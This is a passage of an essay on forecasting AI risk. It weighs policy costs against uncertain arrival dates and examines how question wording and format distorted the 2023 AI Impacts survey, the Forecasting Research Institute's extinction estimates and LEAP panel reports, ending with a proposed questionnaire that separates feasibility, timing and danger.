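Whether people's policy preferences *ought* to change when they hear a new date depends on the policy. A simple rule is to adopt a policy if

probability of the harm × share of the risk the policy removes × loss > cost

The cost of a policy includes any benefits of AI that it delays. Suppose an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $1 billion, it is worth adopting when the probability of disaster is above 0.1%. If it costs $100 billion, the probability has to be above 10%.

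This shows how far one can take the sceptic's remark that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death call for the same response. People with those two estimates should both support the $1 billion policy, but only the more worried person should support the $100 billion one. (The loss from mass death would be far greater than $10 trillion, which lowers both thresholds. *Big bang, low bar* expresses the principle in its title.)

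The rule needs a correction for time, because a policy helps only while it is working. If it takes ten years to set up, it does nothing about AI that arrives in five. We therefore count only the AI that would arrive after the policy takes effect and before it ends:

value of the policy = P(AI arrives while the policy works) × danger × share of the risk removed × loss

Suppose Mei and Tom both think a certain kind of AI has a 10% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster soon after it arrives. They disagree only about when the AI will arrive.

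| The AI arrives | Mei | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 50% | 5% |
| In 5 to 15 years | 30% | 15% |
| In 15 to 50 years | 10% | 60% |
| Later or never | 10% | 20% |

They consider three policies. The first requires companies to report serious AI incidents, starting almost immediately and continuing for 50 years. The second funds emergency monitoring inside AI companies for the next five years. The third creates a profession of specialist AI safety engineers, who take 15 years to train and then work until year 50.

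| Policy | Share of risk removed | Cost | Value to Mei | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 5% | $10 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| Emergency monitoring | 20% | $50 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Safety engineers | 20% | $50 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion |

Mei and Tom both consider incident reports worthwhile, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about dates before adopting that policy. Only Mei considers emergency monitoring worthwhile. Someone who heard Tom oppose it might assume he thinks AI is safe, although he and Mei give the same estimate of the danger.

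Only Tom finds the engineers worth the cost, so a later date can be a reason to support a policy. It also isn't necessarily a reason to wait. If Tom spreads his 60% evenly over the 35 years, he sees an 8.6% chance that the AI arrives during the gap left by a five-year delay in training, which would cost him about $17 billion in lost protection. Waiting makes sense for him only if he expects to learn something worth more than that.

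In these figures, a dollar in 40 years is worth the same as a dollar today. If Tom discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that the AI arrives in the middle of each period, the engineers are worth about $46 billion to him, slightly less than they cost. The incident reports are worth about $19 billion, which is still more than they cost.

Similar reasoning applies to jobs. Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, change them gradually or create new ones. This argument is strongest for cheap or flexible measures that would help in each case. McGuire warns in *The Coming AI Backlash* that time to design AI policy in advance is running out, because disruption will come far sooner than most people think. His argument does depend on the date, since governments have longer to design their policies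 if disruption comes later than he expects, though they might still be wise to begin.

The calculation also suggests another way to read Menon and Zhang's results. A universal basic income is a permanent programme, and many people support or oppose it for reasons unrelated to AI, so a new date for automation gives them little reason to change their minds. But most people who retrained in 2024 would be near retirement or past it by 2060, so someone who believed the 2060 warning should have been less keen to fund retraining immediately than someone who believed the 2026 one. Support for retraining barely moved, which suggests that people didn't believe the dates or weren't thinking about when the money would be useful.

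### When the date passes

A warning that gives a date can publicly turn out to be wrong. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report that at the end of 2025 the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. They found no significant response in layoffs so far, but neither this two-year period nor Amodei's five-year period has ended.

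*The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* (Pethokoukis, 2026) compares today's fears with an earlier scare about automation, which also came at a time of low unemployment, and suggests that history may have a lesson for people who are worried now. This is evidence that commentators use old alarms to argue against new ones, but it doesn't measure whether readers trust the new warnings less as a result.

A missed date should reduce trust in a forecaster more when the warning was more confident. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable, and that if the forecaster isn't, the predicted event has only a 5% chance of happening. If the deadline passes without the event, the reader's trust should fall from 50% to about 17% if the forecaster had given the event an 80% chance, but only to about 46% if the forecaster had said 20%.

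The reason a predicted harm didn't happen also matters. A forecaster might warn that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030 and that unemployment will then reach 20%. If AI still can't do the work in 2030, the forecaster was wrong about timing, and readers have learned almost nothing about how such AI would affect jobs. If AI can do the work and unemployment is still low, the forecaster may have been wrong about the effects, which is a better reason to worry less.

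It is unclear whether the public distinguishes timing from danger. People who don't might treat any missed date as proof that there was never a danger. Researchers could test this by telling some participants about a failed forecast, then asking when they expect advanced AI and, separately, how dangerous it would be once it existed. If only the expected date changed, a failed forecast would do fairly little harm. If the danger ratings fell as well, people who give warnings would have a strong reason to leave out dates they aren't sure of.

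A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. If governments respond to a forecast of disaster by 2030 and the disaster doesn't come, critics can say the forecaster was wrong, and the forecaster can say the response worked. Forecasters can make that dispute easier to settle by stating in advance what would happen without a response, but only if somebody can later tell how much the response achieved.

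## How to ask for forecasts without mixing the questions

Researchers can keep feasibility, timing and danger apart only if their respondents do too, and a small change in wording can alter which question respondents think they are answering. The best evidence for this comes from surveys that ask the same question in several ways.

### All tasks and all jobs

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied, or 15%. The researchers kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people who were already worried about AI. They also gave different versions of many questions to randomly chosen groups, so when two versions got very different answers, the wording is a more likely cause than differences between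 the groups.

Grace and colleagues described human-level AI in two ways:

- All tasks: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- All jobs: for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all jobs. That order makes little sense because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs should be the same or earlier.

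Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap unless people ignored it. Grace and colleagues suspect that some did. Also, only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates.

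The assumption that science continues without disruption probably explains only a little of the gap between the two forecasts. According to figures in Adamczewski, the forecast for all jobs reached 20% in 2051, when the forecast for all tasks had passed 50%. For possible disruption alone to explain that gap, researchers would have to believe there was at least a 60% chance of a war or other disaster setting science back by then (since 40% × 50% = 20%).

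These answers are now mainly of historical interest, since AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem, which the same researchers expected to take 27 years. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and its *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but no full report seems to have appeared since. The journal version of the older work, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also came out in October 2025 and covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

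### Years or probabilities

Half of the researchers received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half received numbers of years and gave probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
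| All jobs | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70 | 10% within 50 years |

After curve-fitting, the forecast for all tasks reached 50% in 17 years among people who gave years and in 34 years among people who gave probabilities, so the format alone doubled the forecast wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and weighted them equally, so their forecast of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

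Adamczewski goes further and combines tasks with jobs. His forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also takes the median of people's probabilities rather than the mean, which accounts for some of the change. He combines tasks and jobs because readers otherwise choose whichever date they like. Of seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for all tasks and one gave both. A combined figure prevents that but hides the inconsistency, so where there is room it seems better to print both dates with their definitions.

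Another problem is how Grace and colleagues recorded doubts about feasibility. Some people who had to give a number of years typed "never" or "infinity", and the researchers entered these answers as 100 million years. This hardly affects a median, but it turns the view that something won't happen into a very late date.

At most about 1% of those who answered can have done this, because each would have been entered at 100 million years and the mean answer for a 90% chance of automating all jobs was only about 1.01 million. In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, 16.5% answered "never" at the same level of probability. They asked different people about an easier milestone, which if anything should have led fewer to answer "never". People may be much more likely to give that answer when it is offered as an option.

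### Four questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues asked each person one of three questions about extinction, shown in the first three rows below. Nearly everyone also answered the question in the last row.

| What people judged | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
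| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same harm | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, assuming that machines able to do every task will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is more than chance would easily produce, and the order was the same in the 2022 survey. Psychologists have long known that people can judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. That may have happened here, since "inability to control" supplies a cause.

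The last row is stranger because the mean fell to 9% even though the question assumes that the machines exist. That assumption removes doubt about feasibility, so it should raise the estimate, or at least not lower it. "Extremely bad" is also, if anything, a wider category than extinction or disempowerment. Dividing 16.2% by 9% to estimate the chance that the machines will exist would give 180%.

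The format is the most likely explanation. For the last row, people divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they had to leave some probability for the other four. For the other rows, they typed a single number.

The 100-year limit made little difference. This may be because most people expect any such disaster to come within a century, or because many chose 5% as a round number meaning "unlikely but not negligible".

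AI Impacts emphasises that all four medians are at least 5%, and that people who had thought little about the subject also gave 5%. This is good evidence that the typical AI researcher in 2023 didn't dismiss the risk. But a calculation that needs one conditional and one unconditional figure is still unreliable, because the inconsistencies are as large as the quantity being measured.

AI Impacts also acknowledges that the questions leave the type of harm unclear. They combine extinction with disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other risks in their written answers. Someone who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as someone who expects people to survive but be disempowered.

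*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the question in the first row. The condition it added and the answer ranges it used may explain part of the gap between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers.

### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect from the question's format when it surveyed members of the public for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. The median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it showed people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

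The examples and the format changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader attributed the effect to the examples. Another expected it to survive with very few examples, because people mostly meet odds in connection with rare events such as winning the lottery. Comparing four groups would settle the question: percentages and odds, each with and without examples.

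Neither answer is obviously correct. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because smaller percentages look odd. The lightning example may equally make people think that a tiny number is expected. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant one in a million, because people who felt they had to give a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

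That is a fair defence of the 5% median, but it helps less with the very low estimates. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. When two people give 0.001% and 0.00001%, it is hard to know whether they disagree about AI or just have different habits with small numbers.

### Forecasting an event or a vote

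In 2025 the institute made a different kind of mistake in the first report from its LEAP panel. It had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the rapid, moderate or slow scenario as the best match for what had happened. It reported their answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

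A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. To see how far the two can diverge, suppose that Nadia and Luis are both on the panel:

| | Nadia | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress will be rapid | 11% | 33% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it is | 85% | 60% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 15% | 5% |
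| Predicted share, on average | 23% | 23% |

For Nadia the calculation is 11% × 85% + 89% × 15% ≈ 23%. Luis thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as she does, and they give the same answer. (The institute scored panellists by their squared errors, which makes this average the best answer. Someone who simply predicted the likeliest result would say 15% in Nadia's position.)

Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't fully repair the data, because some panellists had misread the question too. At least one superforecaster said so publicly. We don't know how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of the share of panellists they expected to choose it.

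The report had also left out the words "best match". A panellist can choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without expecting everything in it to happen. A panellist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes, which includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, still has to choose "slow".

The institute asked about the panel because anyone will be able to count its votes in 2030, though people may disagree about whether progress was rapid. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The simplest solution is to ask panellists for their own probability of rapid progress as well, then for the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if they themselves think progress has been rapid, and the share if they don't. Their own probability couldn't be scored, but readers would know what it was.

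### Belief and plausibility

Even a clear question about an event usually asks for one number. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that one number is a poor summary when people are mostly ignorant of the facts. He gives the example of a six-sided die where you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the rest.

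- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side certainly has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show one is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- Probability, if you judge only by the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

If C, N and I are the shares of an expert's judgment that go to catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, then

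belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn uses this to reinterpret the gap between the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration, rounding their estimates to 25% and 0.1%:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

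On these figures, the groups agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn presents this as mathematically possible, not as what the participants thought. Nobody asked them, and their arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

In practice, he proposes only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those seem like good questions to add, but replacing probability altogether would lose several things.

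A range of probabilities doesn't always give a clear basis for decisions. If a policy is worth adopting only when the chance of disaster is above 10%, a government can't decide from a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% alone. The range may accurately reflect what people know, but the government still needs a rule for turning it into a decision.

No such rule is obviously right. Lohn's formula divides the ignorance in proportion to the evidence. Someone could just as well split it evenly, because an unseen side is as likely to have a star as not. The probability of a star would then be 5/12, or 42%, rather than 33%, and the worried expert's 25% would become almost 50%.

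Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each judgment is ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict between the two experts. Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts conflict as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probability, since analysts have had more practice with probability, but he does not consider accuracy the main reason to change.

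Belief and plausibility don't separate feasibility, timing and danger either. An expert who reports 99.8% ignorance about a catastrophe by 2100 could be unsure whether advanced AI is possible, when it will arrive or what it will do. Lohn's two extra questions would be more useful if researchers asked them separately about feasibility, timing and danger.

### A short questionnaire

A better survey would start with definitions. In this example, which borrows its definitions from LEAP, "this AI" outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost, and a "catastrophe" kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers below are invented.

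| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Could anyone ever build this AI, given enough time? | 92% |
| 2. When will it first exist? | By 2040: 50% |
| | From 2041 to 2100: 30% |
| | After 2100: 8% |
| | Never: 12% |
| 3. If it first exists by 2040, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe that begins within 20 years of its arrival? | 20% |
| 4. If it first exists from 2041 to 2100, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe that begins within 20 years of its arrival? | 5% |
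| 5. Overall, how likely is it that this AI will arrive by 2100 and cause a catastrophe that begins within 20 years of its arrival? | To compare with the answers above |

Question 1 concerns feasibility alone. This respondent sees an 8% chance that nobody could ever build the AI, so "never" in question 2 has to be at least 8%. The other 4 percentage points are for AI that people could build but never do, perhaps because of a ban. Without question 1, a reader couldn't tell how much of "never" belongs to each case.

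Questions 3 and 4 hold the arrival period fixed, much as a scenario holds capability fixed. They cover the 20 years after arrival because a deadline of 2100 would leave less time for harm if AI arrived late. None of the questions mentions worry, so respondents don't have to combine a date with a judgment about priorities, the way Field's respondents did.

The product formula, applied to each period, gives the overall probability that the answers imply:

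50% × 20% + 30% × 5% = 10% + 1.5% = 11.5%

Question 5 is a check, so half of the respondents should see it before the other questions and half after, since people who have just given the parts may simply calculate the total. In question 2, researchers should also ask some people for dates and others for probabilities, because the results from 2023 suggest the format used here will produce later dates. People should be able to answer questions 3 to 5 with either a percentage or odds.

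Anyone who wants Lohn's measures can add them to questions 3 and 4. Suppose the respondent's 20% in question 3 comes from a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 80%. Then early AI contributes between 2.5 and 40 percentage points to the total. The respondent is evidently much less sure about the danger than the single figure suggested.

### When the parts and the total disagree

Suppose the respondent had answered 5% to question 5. Then either at least one answer is wrong or the respondent understood the questions differently from the researcher. They may have been thinking of human extinction, for instance, which is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. So the researcher should check the definitions first.

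If the definitions aren't the problem, the researcher should show the respondent the 11.5% and ask which answer they want to change. Any of these would make the answers consistent:

| Change | New answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI that arrives by 2040 is less dangerous | 7% danger instead of 20% | 5% |
| AI is less dangerous whenever it arrives | 8.7% and 2.2% instead of 20% and 5% | 5% |
| AI will probably arrive later | 6.7% by 2040 and 73.3% from 2041 to 2100 | 5% |
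| The overall answer was too low | No change to the parts | 11.5% |

The first three changes give the same total but express different views. A respondent who lowers their estimate of the danger has become less worried about AI itself. One who moves the dates later is just as worried about AI that arrives by 2040 but now thinks it is unlikely to arrive by then. Reaching 5% this way means cutting the chance of arrival by 2040 from 50% to less than 7%, and many people who see that will decide that their dates weren't what needed changing.

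If the respondent's overall answer were 30%, no change of dates could account for it, because neither danger figure is above 20%. Either the respondent thinks this AI is more dangerous than they said, or they are including catastrophes caused by weaker AI, which need a separate question.

The researcher shouldn't choose the correction or average 5% and 11.5%. People's direct answers may reflect something that the parts leave out, and there is no good evidence about which kind of answer is more accurate. It is better to publish the original answers along with the revised ones. If most people revise the same question, its wording may be the problem.

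### Limits of conditional questions

Questions 3 and 4 are hard to answer well. Someone who expects this AI in 2035 has to imagine that it didn't arrive until 2070, and the reason for the delay matters. The technical problems may have been harder than they thought, or governments may have slowed development after an accident. The 5% in question 4 averages over all such histories. A deliberate delay is only one of them, and it might be safer or more dangerous than the others, so we can't conclude from 20% and 5% that delaying AI until after 2040 would remove three-quarters of the danger.

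Many of the answers can never be scored. If the AI arrives in 2035, nobody will find out whether 5% was a good estimate for AI that first arrives in 2070. Even the 20% would be hard to judge, because seeing whether a catastrophe happens once is weak evidence of whether the chance was 20% or 2%. Researchers can check people's forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores or incidents involving AI agents, but a person who is good at those may not be good at judging the danger of AI that doesn't exist yet.

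The definitions can also fail to settle the question, because two experts might look at the same system in 2038 and disagree about whether it outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The researchers could appoint a panel to decide, but then anyone forecasting the date would also have to forecast the panel's judgment, as LEAP's members did.
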